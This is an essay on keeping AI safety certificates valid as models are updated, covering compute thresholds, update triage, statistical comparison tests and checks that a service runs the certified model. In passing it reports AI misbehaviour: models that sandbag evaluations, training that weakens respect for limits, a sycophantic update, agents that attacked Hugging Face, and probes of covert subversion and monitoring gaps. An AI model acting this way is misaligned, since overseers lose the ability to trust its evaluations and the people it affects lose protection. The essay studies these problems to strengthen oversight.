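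Regulators like to use training compute as a measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original's training compute. The guidelines behind this rule are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that if the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is one-third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and one-third of 10²³ for any other.

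An earlier draft was much stricter for large models. The draft's threshold was about 3 × 10²¹ operations, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. The final rule's threshold for a model trained with 10²⁵ operations is roughly a thousand times that.

The one-third rule decides who has legal duties. As a test of which updates are dangerous it would be nearly useless, as a rough calculation shows. Training takes about six operations per weight for each word fragment. Meta trained the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion fragments, or some 7.2 × 10²³ operations, and a third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning the same model once on 100 examples of 500 fragments each takes

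6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁴) = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ operations,

which is a hundred-millionth of the threshold. Yet researchers have weakened models' refusals with about that many harmless examples. The Commission itself expects few current modifications to reach the threshold, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A company that did come close could stop at 30%, or perhaps divide the work with a partner.

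The rule also does not apply to the original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that any further training by the original provider, before or after release, is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. The provider's ordinary duties still apply.

### Capability and access

Anthropic used to have a numerical threshold for deciding when a more capable model needed a new assessment. As of May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a comprehensive assessment if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed that way. A model qualified if its "effective compute" had increased fourfold, meaning that it improved on relevant tests as much as the company would expect from training the older model with four times the computation. It also qualified after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and better ways of using the model. An Anthropic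 executive could also choose to order an assessment. The policy required no further testing in other cases.

Comparing each model with the last fully assessed one was a good choice, because two successive doublings then count as a fourfold increase. But the rule was based on ability, and a model can start answering dangerous requests without becoming more able. A developer could also avoid a new assessment by testing half-heartedly, or by using tests on which the older model already scored nearly full marks.

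The 2026 policy replaces the number with a judgement. Anthropic will publish an extra analysis when it releases a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. It will do the same within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. A judgement is probably better suited to a field where old tests stop being informative, but an outsider can't easily show that the company should have decided differently.

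Changes in access are easier to observe. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, bases its "substantial modification" trigger on such changes, and it may miss quiet retraining. A developer might also avoid the trigger by calling a wide preview a test, since the bill does not count giving a model to a third party as deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

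The European Code of Practice, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, has broader grounds for revising a risk report. Besides retraining and new tools, they include more computing time per answer and material changes in how people use the model or build it into other products. OpenAI has adopted a similar rule for its European reports, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Changes of use are the hardest of these to detect, because customers can start using a chatbot for a new purpose without the developer releasing anything.

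### Safeguards and incidents

When Anthropic describes a safeguard in a risk report, it commits to either keeping the safeguard or tracking and reporting noteworthy changes, generally in the next report. That seems reasonable for a company's public reporting, but a certificate that relied on the safeguard could be wrong for up to six months before anyone outside the company learned of the change.

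A developer could also loosen a filter gradually. Suppose each of eight updates lets through 10% more harmful requests than the version before it. Each increase is small, but together they more than double the number of harmful requests that get through (1.1⁸ is about 2.1). Comparing every update with the certified version, instead of the previous one, reveals the total increase. This comparison does not help when attackers improve and the safeguard stays the same.

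Incidents can reveal problems that the other triggers miss, but only after something has gone wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw failures that existing tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* reports that in August 2026 the company described a two-week pause in some training and said it was holding back its largest planned run while it gathered more evidence. An incident can also invalidate the standard as well as the certificate. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI called its original safety framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack autonomously.

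The Code of Practice sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, from two days for grave disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. Near misses are grounds for revising a risk report but have no reporting deadline, which gives a developer a reason to classify an incident as a near miss. A developer that monitors its users less will find fewer incidents.

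### Europe's shortcut for similar models

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also allows less scrutiny of models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, with the developer judging each kind of severe risk separately. The reference model must either have completed a full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. The developer must also know the reference model's design and behaviour well and have no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

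The newer model qualifies if it meets three conditions. The developer must foresee no materially different way for it to cause the harm in question. The model must score no higher than the reference on suitable lightweight tests, apart from measurement error and minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. The developer must also know of no difference in design, tools, behaviour or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk materially. Where information is uncertain, the developer must leave a wide safety margin.

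A model that qualifies needs no outside evaluation for that risk, and the developer does not have to give outside evaluators free access to it after release. If the reference later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

This makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of an assessed model but is less convincing for updates. The rule about scores seems written with capabilities in mind, and a model that holds back in tests would pass it. The condition about known differences is also easier to meet for a developer that hasn't looked for any. For example, a developer that hasn't tested refusals in Zulu since the update won't know of a difference there. A certification scheme could borrow the idea of a reference model but should have the outside evaluator make the comparison, or at least check it.

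### Certificates that lapse

Brundage and colleagues propose a "live certification" in which the evaluator writes the triggers for a new review into the certificate. The evaluator lists the conditions on which the finding depends, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model, and defines what would count as a material change. When a material change occurs, the evaluator flags or downgrades the certificate until it has reviewed the change. Developers are expected to warn evaluators of changes in advance, and evaluators are expected to avoid overreacting to trivial ones.

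They match the frequency of checks to how fast things change. Governance, safety culture and security change slowly, so a deep review once or twice a year is enough. New training, releases and incidents each call for a review when they happen. Settings, the model's observable behaviour and patterns of use can change within hours and need continuous automated monitoring. A certificate for an assistant's safeguards against hacking requests might list these assumptions:

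| Assumption | What would break it | Who checks, and when |
|---|---|---|
| The weights match a recorded fingerprint | Any further training | Software, continuously |
| The filter runs at its certified settings | A looser setting | Software, from a log that the evaluator can read |
| The model can search the web but has no command line | A new tool | The developer, by notice before launch |
| No general jailbreak for this system is public | Someone publishes one | The evaluator, by trying newly published attacks every week |
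| Staff suspend accounts that keep attacking the filter | Staff cuts or a growing backlog | The evaluator, from interviews and sampled records once a year |

The Code of Practice contains a version of this idea. A developer's risk report must state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its case for acceptable risk would no longer hold, and the developer must revise the report if one of them occurs. But the developer writes the list of conditions, and nothing is suspended when one occurs.

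Live certificates could lapse often. Suppose a certificate has eight assumptions and each has an independent 3% chance of failing in any month. The chance that all eight still hold after six months is 0.97⁴⁸, or about 23%. An evaluator could make the certificate last longer by listing fewer or vaguer assumptions, and developers will press for that. Customers may too, if their contracts require a certified model. Distinguishing certificates under review from withdrawn ones would help, so that a hospital, for example, does not have to switch off its software because a log format changed.

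The larger obstacle is deciding which updates are material. Financial auditors have working thresholds for materiality, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on what should trigger recertification in AI, such as how large a gain in capability would have to be.

### How other fields handle changing products

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical AI agree future updates with it in advance, using "predetermined change control plans", which Congress authorised in December 2022. The manufacturer submits a plan with its application, describing the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application. Changes outside the plan may need a new application.

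The maker of software that flags suspected strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it as more hospitals supply scans, and promise to release a new version only if it still finds at least 92% of strokes in a fixed set of cases. This works because the software has one intended use and doctors can establish the right answer for each scan. A general-purpose model has no comparable list of uses or correct answers, but its developer and an evaluator could agree on similar plans for narrow, frequent changes, such as retraining a filter on newly discovered attacks.

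Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smart cards and operating systems, issues each certificate for a specific version. When the developer changes the product, it identifies the affected parts and explains how the change affects the earlier findings in an impact analysis. The certification body uses this analysis to decide whether the change is minor or major. If the change is minor, the body extends the existing certification to the new version. If it is major, a laboratory evaluates the product again, reusing old results that still apply. A laboratory can also reassess an unchanged product against newer attacks, which AI evaluators would need to do as well.

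Impact analysis requires knowing which parts of a system a change affects. Developers can identify this for changes to an AI system's filters, tools and account rules. But fine-tuning can change weights throughout a model, and nobody can yet tell from those changes how the model will behave. A developer's written analysis of new weights therefore deserves much less trust than its analysis of new software around the model.

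American aviation rules classify a change to an aircraft as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or other features that bear on airworthiness. Every other change is major. Manufacturers can approve minor changes by a method that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has accepted, before sending the agency the supporting data. The FAA must approve major changes. If a change is so extensive that the design needs a substantially complete investigation, the manufacturer must apply for a new type certificate.

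The Boeing 737 MAX shows how this can fail. The FAA approved it in 2017 as an amendment to a certificate from the 1960s. During development, Boeing had widened the conditions in which flight-control software called MCAS could push the nose down. In a 2021 settlement, the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about this change. MCAS contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. The rules already covered important changes, but the regulator depended on the manufacturer to describe them honestly.

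AI evaluators would depend on developers in the same way and would face updates far more often. An engineer can calculate whether a heavier part overloads a wing, but the closest AI evaluators can come is to run the new version and see what it does.

### Sorting updates three ways

A usable scheme would sort each update into one of three groups: record only, a short comparison test, or a full assessment.

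The developer need only record a change that breaks none of the certificate's assumptions and leaves the weights, instructions, tools, safeguards and access as they were. The same applies to going back to an earlier configuration whose certificate is still valid.

A full assessment is necessary if a change leaves one of the certificate's claims essentially untested. This happens when the developer pre-trains a new model, adds a tool that makes a new kind of harm possible, or removes a safeguard that the evaluator's finding relied on. It also happens when an incident shows that the finding was wrong. The evaluator needs to repeat only the affected parts of the assessment. For example, weakening a filter against hacking requests doesn't require new biology tests.

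Every other update, including any other change to the weights or the standing instructions, gets a short comparison, in which the evaluator runs the same tests on the updated and the certified versions. Even small changes are compared, because they have sometimes had large effects. If the updated version does clearly worse, it gets a full assessment. The Code of Practice has a similar middle step, with "lighter-touch" tests at trigger points that the developer chooses in advance and a fuller assessment if the results call for one. Much of this testing would have to be automated. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* recognised in April 2025 that more frequent releases require evaluations that can scale.

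Suppose a certificate covers a coding assistant that can search the web, has a filter against hacking requests and has no command line. Five updates to it might go as follows:

| Update | Group | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The developer cuts the price by 20% | Record only | Attackers can afford more attempts, but the evaluator allowed for a larger budget than this |
| A new instruction tells the assistant to be more careful with legal questions | Short comparison | Instructions that sound cautious can make a model behave worse |
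| More post-training teaches it to persist longer with hard tasks | Short comparison | The weights have changed, and persistence may weaken its respect for limits, so the tests must include long tasks |
| The assistant gets a command line | Full assessment of hacking and of staying within limits | It could now attempt attacks that it could previously only describe |
| The developer tightens the filter hours after someone publishes a jailbreak | Short comparison, after release | Waiting would leave users exposed, but the new filter may have gaps of its own |

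The extra post-training is the hardest update to classify. It resembles the change that made OpenAI cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, so a cautious evaluator might go straight to a full assessment. A short comparison is defensible only if it includes tasks long enough that the model runs into limits and might try to cross them. The price cut would also move up a group if the certificate was based on attackers having a tight budget.

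Two further rules would close the most obvious gaps. The evaluator should repeat the full assessment at least once a year, even if nothing triggers it. The developer should also send the evaluator a complete list of updates, including those it only recorded, so that the evaluator can reclassify a random sample. If a developer has misclassified 30 of 300 recorded updates, a random sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one. If it has misclassified only three, the chance falls to about 27%. Sampling will therefore expose a careless developer much more reliably than one that hides a single important change.

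### Customers' fine-tunes

When a customer fine-tunes a model through a hosted service, at least two organisations could hold a certificate for the resulting variant. The customer knows what the variant is for. The host, which is often also the model's developer, controls the filters and the logs and can switch the variant off. A busy service could host thousands of private variants, and neither party is likely to pay for an assessment of each.

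For the most severe kinds of misuse, certifying the fine-tuning service looks like a workable substitute for assessing each variant. To be certified, the host would have to screen training data, test each variant before serving it, keep its filters running around every variant and stop serving those that fail. Evaluators would check this by posing as hostile customers. They would upload data meant to remove the model's refusals, including datasets in which every example looks innocent, and then try to get dangerous help from the finished variant.

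Developers already accept part of this reasoning. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic left a margin in its capability assessments in case someone modified a model through the company's fine-tuning products, though it acknowledged that such effects were very difficult to estimate. The European Commission's Code requires developers to test safeguards under adversarial pressure and gives fine-tuning attacks as an example.

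An evaluator could also test a random sample of customers' variants. If all 300 variants in a sample pass, fewer than about 1% of the service's variants would probably fail the same test. This is useful evidence about ordinary customers, but the sample could easily miss a customer who wants a dangerous variant. The host would also need its customers' permission, or a way to test variants without revealing private data.

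A service certificate can't show how well a variant does its job. A host running general tests would probably have approved the credit-risk assistant that Seth and colleagues trained, despite its discriminatory reasoning about loans. The lender would need its own assessment for that use. The certificate should therefore list the harms it covers, and the host should tell customers which harms remain their responsibility.

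### Open-weight derivatives

A service certificate gives no assurance about a model once people have downloaded its weights, because they can run it without the host's filters. The original developer could still hold a certificate stating what the model is unable to do. To support it, an evaluator would remove the refusals, train the model on the dangerous task with a stated budget and confirm that it still fell short of the threshold. The certificate would also cover derivatives made with no more effort, and no better data or methods, than the evaluator used. A finding that the original model refuses dangerous requests would not apply to any derivative.

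A certificate like this can lapse, for instance when someone publishes a cheaper training method, but the developer can't recall copies of the released weights. Releasing weights therefore justifies a full assessment beforehand, with a wider margin than for a hosted model.

Makers of derivatives could also obtain their own certificates. In aviation, a company can hold a supplemental type certificate for a major change to an aircraft that another company designed. The maker of a popular medical derivative could similarly have its file assessed, and a hospital could check the file's fingerprint before installing it. A company that runs an open-weight model as a service could have the whole system certified, because it controls the filters.

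European law gives few makers of derivative models a reason to have them certified. A company that passes the one-third threshold generally has to document only its own modification, although the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* notes that full duties apply if the original model has systemic risk. Below the threshold, the maker of a derivative does not count as a provider of a general-purpose model. Unless customers or insurers demand certificates, most derivatives will have none, and a buyer should not assume that the original model's certificate covers them.

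## Testing an update against the certified version

The short comparison tests whether an update made the model worse by more than an agreed amount. The developer of the certified coding assistant has trained it to persist longer with hard tasks, so the evaluator has to check whether it still refuses dangerous requests and stays within its limits about as well as before.

### What to run

The evaluator first records exactly which two versions it is comparing, in the same detail as on the original certificate. Apart from the update, both versions should run in the same set-up. If the developer also tightened a filter, the filter could hide that the updated model is less safe, so the evaluator should also compare the two models without the filter.

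Next, the evaluator reruns a fixed set of tests. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends drawing these tests from core tasks and previously observed failures. The wording of the answers may change, but the evaluator looks for weakened refusals, new factual errors and leaks of sensitive information. *Alteron* (2026) describes a tool for testing text classifiers that stores the test set with its own fingerprint, so that every version is tested on the same inputs. In a pilot, some new versions performed better overall but failed more often on inputs where the decision should have stayed the same.

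An old test set probably covers little of what has just changed, so the evaluator adds new tests. For the coding assistant, these would be long tasks with obstacles, such as a missing password or a folder the user has put off limits. *RADE* (2026) similarly recommends testing each update on a persistent set and a fresh one.

### A non-inferiority test, worked through

A non-inferiority test checks statistically whether a new version is worse than the old one by less than a margin fixed in advance, if it is worse at all. Researchers use these tests to show that a new drug works about as well as an existing one. To test an update, the evaluator assumes that it is worse than the certified version by at least the margin, and passes it only if the results would be unlikely under that assumption.

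Suppose the certified assistant gives harmful answers to 2% of hostile requests, and the evaluator sets a margin of one percentage point. The evaluator wants at most a 5% chance of passing an update that adds a full point, and an 80% chance of passing one that adds nothing. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a general formula for comparing two models. Adapted to this case, with independent trials, the number needed for each version is

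*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the failure rate (0.02) and *d* is the margin (0.01). The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% error rate and the 80% chance of passing. The term 2*p*(1 − *p*) reflects the random scatter in both versions' results. This gives

*n* = 6.185 × 0.0392 / 0.0001 ≈ 2,400.

After the trials, the evaluator subtracts the certified version's failure rate from the updated version's and adds 1.645 standard errors to allow for chance. The update passes if the total is below one percentage point. If the certified version failed 48 times in 2,400 trials, the updated version could fail up to 55 times in the same number of trials and still pass.

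Even with this many trials, one harmless update in five would fail the test. An update that is slightly worse but still acceptable is less likely to pass. If its true failure rate were 2.5%, the evaluator would need about 10,900 trials per version to have an 80% chance of passing it.

The margin matters most, because halving it quadruples the number of trials. Even a margin of one percentage point would allow 1,000 more harmful answers a month from a service that receives 100,000 dangerous requests a month. Long autonomous tasks cost too much to run enough trials for even a one-point margin. With 30 attempts per version, an evaluator could realistically rule out only an increase of about nine points or more in a failure that occurs 2% of the time.

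### Failing to find harm

Passing an update whenever the tests find no statistically significant harm rewards weak testing. If an evaluator ran 100 trials of each version and saw two failures with the certified version and six with the updated one, the difference would not be significant, even though the observed failure rate had tripled.

*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) simulated an update that was slightly worse than allowed in one of 32 categories of use, with 512 test examples per category. A rule that blocked updates only when it found statistically significant harm released this one 99.7% of the time. A non-inferiority test released it 2.6% of the time.

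They also tried certifying small models that recognise handwritten digits. Every proposed update failed, even in a series where further training had raised average accuracy, because there were only 35 to 37 test examples per digit. They have not shown that the method can certify language-model updates at a realistic cost.

### Giving both versions the same prompts

Some prompts are hard for any version of a model, so giving both versions the same prompts removes much of the variation in difficulty from the comparison. This multiplies the required number of trials by 1 − *r*, where *r* is the correlation between the two versions' results on the same prompt. At a correlation of 0.5, the evaluator needs half as many trials as when each version gets different prompts.

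| Margin | Independent trials per version | Shared prompts, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 610 | 300 |
| 1 point | 2,400 | 1,200 |
| 0.5 points | 9,700 | 4,800 |
| 0.1 points | 242,000 | 121,000 |

In 40 comparisons of different models from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that pairing cut the required number by a median factor of 2.15, with a range from 1.33 to 5.39. Two versions of the same model may agree more often, which would reduce the number further, but an evaluator should measure the correlation in a pilot before relying on it.

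*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains that only the prompts on which two versions get different results carry information about which is better. In the example with 1,200 shared prompts, there would be about 24 of these. That is few enough for an evaluator to read every pair of answers, and they should do so because a few grading mistakes could change the verdict. With so few disagreements, an exact calculation is also safer than the normal approximation.

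Kotawala found that three of five common formulas and calculators give half the correct number of prompts if the user multiplies their output by 1 − *r*. In one example, they gave 515 prompts when the correct number was 1,028.

### Small losses that add up

If an evaluator compares each monthly update only with the version before it and allows the failure rate to rise by one percentage point each time, twelve updates could all pass while raising the rate from 2% to 14% over a year. If the evaluator compares every update with the original certified version instead, the limit stays at 3%.

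Drug researchers call this gradual decline "bio-creep". Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated it for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019). In their simulation, a developer kept submitting versions that were a little worse on one measure and slightly better on another. When the regulator compared each version only with the last approved one, the share of true cases that the software caught fell from 79% to about 72%. It stayed at about 78% when the regulator required each new version to be acceptable compared with every previously approved version.

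Comparing updates only with the original version has a different weakness, which is that later updates can undo earlier improvements. If an early update cuts the failure rate from 2% to 0.5%, a later one could raise it to nearly 3% and still pass. In another of Feng and colleagues' simulations, the software improved and then alternately declined and recovered. Accuracy ended at about 75% when the regulator compared updates only with the first version, and at 80% when it compared them with all approved versions.

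Evaluators could reasonably be required to compare each update with both the original version and the best version approved since. The developer would have to keep both versions available to evaluators, even after it stopped selling them.

### Twenty tests and a hundred candidates

An evaluator who runs many tests will sometimes raise an alarm about a harmless update. If each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

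1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The evaluator could lower each test's false-alarm rate to 0.25%, which brings the overall chance of a false alarm down to about 5%, but the tests would then miss more real harm. When a test that only looks for warning signs raises an alarm, it is better to repeat that test on new prompts.

In a non-inferiority test, the evaluator starts by assuming that the update is harmful. If an update must pass all 20 tests, the evaluator doesn't need a stricter error rate for each one, because a harmful update would still have to pass the test for the harm it causes. But if the tests are independent and each passes a harmless update 80% of the time, a harmless update has only about a 1% chance of passing all 20. To raise that chance to about 82%, each test would need a 99% pass rate for harmless updates, which takes about 6,200 trials per version instead of 2,400. An evaluator should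 therefore choose a few decisive tests in advance and use the rest to look for problems worth investigating.

Developers can also exploit chance by submitting many versions. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidate updates, all slightly worse than allowed, and tested each at the usual 5% error rate. At least one passed in 97.5% of simulations. Dividing the permitted error rate by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. The simplest protection is for the developer to choose one candidate, using its own data, before the evaluator starts. If that candidate fails, a repaired version needs new test data or a retesting plan agreed in advance.

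### Test sets wear out

A developer that knows the prompts in a fixed test set can train the model to do well on them, or keep choosing whichever version scores best. Suppose an update cuts the failure rate on those prompts from 2% to 0.5% but raises it on new prompts of the same kind from 2% to 4%. An evaluator who used only the fixed set would report an improvement.

The evaluator can check whether the developer has trained towards the test by writing new prompts for each update and giving them to both the certified and updated versions. If the update improves much more on the old prompts than on the new ones, that suggests the developer has done so. The old prompts are still useful for checking that known faults haven't returned. The evaluator should replace the prompts that decide the result after each use, since a developer that hosts the test can usually record them.

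### Looking for changes nobody expected

Standard tests find only the problems their designers thought of, which is partly why OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update passed. An evaluator can look for unexpected changes by giving both versions a wide range of ordinary requests and comparing the answers.

The simplest measure, described in *RADE*, is the share of requests on which the two versions make different choices, such as when one answers and the other refuses. Comparing the choices also shows the evaluator which cases to read. If both versions answer, the measure misses changes in the content of their answers, so it would not have revealed GPT-4o's flattery.

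Another language model can read pairs of answers and describe the patterns it finds. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found that an improved version of this approach performed about as well as one that uses interpretable features extracted by a separate neural network. This is encouraging for evaluators who can see only a model's answers, because the approach requires nothing else from the model.

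Evaluators with access to a model's output probabilities or internal features can compare versions in more detail. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that two versions give to each possible next word fragment. The differences can reveal what an update trained the model to do, even on text unrelated to that training. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares the internal features of two models and recommends its method as a first step that needs further validation. An evaluator should treat anything found by either method as a lead and write a proper test for it.

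### Extending, restricting or withdrawing the certificate

If the update passes the decisive tests and the inspection finds nothing serious, the evaluator extends the certificate to the new version, which it identifies by fingerprint. The extension should also list the tests and margins and name the version used for comparison.

If the update fails in one area, the evaluator can restrict the certificate. Suppose the more persistent coding assistant refuses dangerous requests as well as before but ignores users' limits more often on long tasks. The evaluator could certify it for short, supervised tasks and require a full assessment before it works alone for hours. A restriction like this makes sense only if the developer can enforce it.

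When the results are inconclusive, Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the old version in use. The evaluator may collect more data, but only under a plan that accounts for repeated looks at the results. Otherwise the evaluator could keep adding trials until the update passed by chance.

The evaluator should withdraw the certificate from a version that has clearly become unsafe. It may also have to withdraw the original certificate if both versions do badly on a new test. An update passes a non-inferiority test if it is no worse than the certified version, even when that version is dangerous, so the evaluator needs to check the original pass mark too.

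### Fingerprints show which file, but not which service

Even a careful comparison is of little use if customers receive a different model. An evaluator with access to the weights can check for this using their cryptographic fingerprint. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes how to do this quickly for very large models. The software divides the file into pieces, calculates a code for each on graphics processors, and combines the codes into a single fingerprint.

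A matching fingerprint shows that two files are the same, but not that the company's servers are using that file or running it correctly. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault in Anthropic's service that prevented the model from choosing its most likely next word fragments. A fingerprint of the weights would not have revealed the fault, which went undetected for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions.

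An evaluator who has the weights can also check a sample of the service's answers by replaying them. The answers may differ even if the model is unchanged, because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and workload. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, 1,000 runs of the same question produced 80 different answers, even though the model was set to always choose the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word). In their method, the evaluator uses the same random seed as the service, after which more than 98% of tokens match. With 300 tokens of output, the method almost perfectly detected a model compressed to 4-bit numbers. It needs the weights and, for ordinary randomised answers, the seed. Outsiders rarely have either for a closed model.

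### Comparing outputs through an interface

Evaluators without the weights can compare answers statistically. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts to two services several times and calculate how much the two sets of answers differ:

*D* = *S*(*A*, *A*) + *S*(*B*, *B*) − 2*S*(*A*, *B*)

*S* is the average number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt share a word fragment. If *A* and *B* come from the same model, *D* should be close to zero. The evaluator then shuffles the answers between the two sets many times to see how large *D* becomes by chance.

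With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as compression and hidden watermarks. It also detected light fine-tuning more than half the time. When Gao and colleagues tried it on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, 11 gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta published. Each test cost less than a dollar. But a difference may be harmless, and the test does not measure safety.

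A provider can make a substitution much harder to detect by using the other model for only some requests. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that the same kind of test did no better than chance when a compressed model supplied 20% of the answers. A provider that recognises the evaluator's prompts could also answer those with the certified model and use a different model for everyone else.

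Output tests can also wrongly reject honest providers. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that three earlier methods, including model equality testing, rejected every honest service tested that ran Qwen3.5-27B with its reasoning mode switched off. They instead list all authorised configurations and reject a service only if its answers are consistent with none of them. For that model, this cut false rejections from 68.6% to 1.4% with the same evidence. Across 18 settings, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the full method detected 97% of substitutes at a 1% false-rejection rate. It also detected a version of Qwen3.5-27B with its refusals removed, but missed some models made by blending the original weights with those of a closely related model.

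A safety certificate should authorise only configurations that the evaluator has assessed. To check whether a model still matches the certified version, the evaluator needs a trustworthy sample to compare it with. For closed models, Lu and colleagues take this sample from the developer's own service. This helps to catch a dishonest reseller, but not a developer that has changed the model everywhere. The evaluator should therefore save answers from the certified version during the original assessment.

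### Attested hardware

Attested hardware comes closest to proving which model a customer is using. A secure chip isolates the program from the rest of the computer and signs a record of the software it has loaded. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed a system that runs an evaluator's tests in this isolated environment and links the results to fingerprints of the weights, test program and questions. Customers can later check that their answers come from a model whose weights have the same fingerprint.

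Their prototype ran a small Llama model, compressed to 4-bit numbers, on ordinary processors. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 word fragments, compared with $0.12 for an uncompressed copy on a graphics processor without the protection. Secure graphics processors are much more practical. Cai and colleagues found that the protection slowed a small model on one Nvidia H100 by about 3% to 16%. The largest models need several processors, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes newer systems that also protect the links between them.

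The customer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the software that calculates the fingerprint. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) notes that these systems require particular Nvidia-style secure processors and do not work on Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium chips. A mathematical proof that the model ran correctly would remove the need to trust the hardware, but the most efficient full system the paper cites takes 71 to 93 times as long as the model takes to process its input.

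For most closed models, an embedded evaluator could start with simpler checks: comparing fingerprints of the weights on a random sample of servers, replaying some answers, and running output tests from ordinary customer accounts. The developer would have to let the evaluator choose the servers and times.

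## How many evaluators would be needed

About 100 people working full-time could probably assess the new models and updates of five leading developers. Having a second team repeat everything would take about 200, and checking every public fine-tune by hand would take thousands. These figures are rough, because nobody has run a certification scheme for AI models and the work per assessment varies greatly.

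The calculation itself is simple:

*people* = *D* × *R* × (*M* × *a* + *U* × *b*)

*D* is the number of developers and *R* is the number of risk areas, such as biology or hacking. Each developer produces *M* new models and *U* updates a year. *a* is the number of person-years needed to assess one new model in one risk area, and *b* is the number needed for one update. A person-year here means 220 working days spent on assessments, so someone who spends half the year on research supplies only half a person-year.

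### What recent assessments took

The best public basis for estimating *a* is Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI. According to thezvi, Apollo will have a team of six working inside the company for four months, or two person-years. The team will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company's intentions, and whether its safeguards would detect this. The two person-years would therefore cover roughly one risk area at one developer. These are planned figures, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* notes that Apollo had not said when the pilot would begin.

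Other recent assessments needed far less work.

| Assessment | People | Time | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo: covert subversion at OpenAI (planned) | 6 | 4 months | 2.0 |
| METR and Redwood: OpenAI's internal monitoring, July to August 2026 | 2 | 3 weeks | About 0.15 |
| METR and Redwood: the Hugging Face incident | 3 | 6 days on site | About 0.08, plus writing |
| METR: part of Anthropic's internal monitoring | 1 | 3 weeks | About 0.07 |

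The dates and team size for the monitoring pilot come from CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, and those for the Anthropic exercise come from METR's list of its work. The largest figure is nearly 30 times the smallest, mainly because the short assessments addressed much narrower questions. Pre-release tests are often short too. Some evaluators get less than a week with a model, while others get more than 20 working days.

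Broader work inside a developer takes longer. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received equipment, office space and access to internal systems at Anthropic in October 2026. If all six stayed for a year, they would spend six person-years at one company. METR staff had already spent "the last few months" investigating how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, according to their colleague Ajeya Cotra, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

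Even six people may be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that a team that size would spend most of its time keeping up with the company's documents. He notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. The amount of reading is a real problem, though Krell sells security services and has no inside knowledge of the METR project.

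### Six days on the Hugging Face incident

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outsiders investigate what the agents had done and why. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they say they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits.

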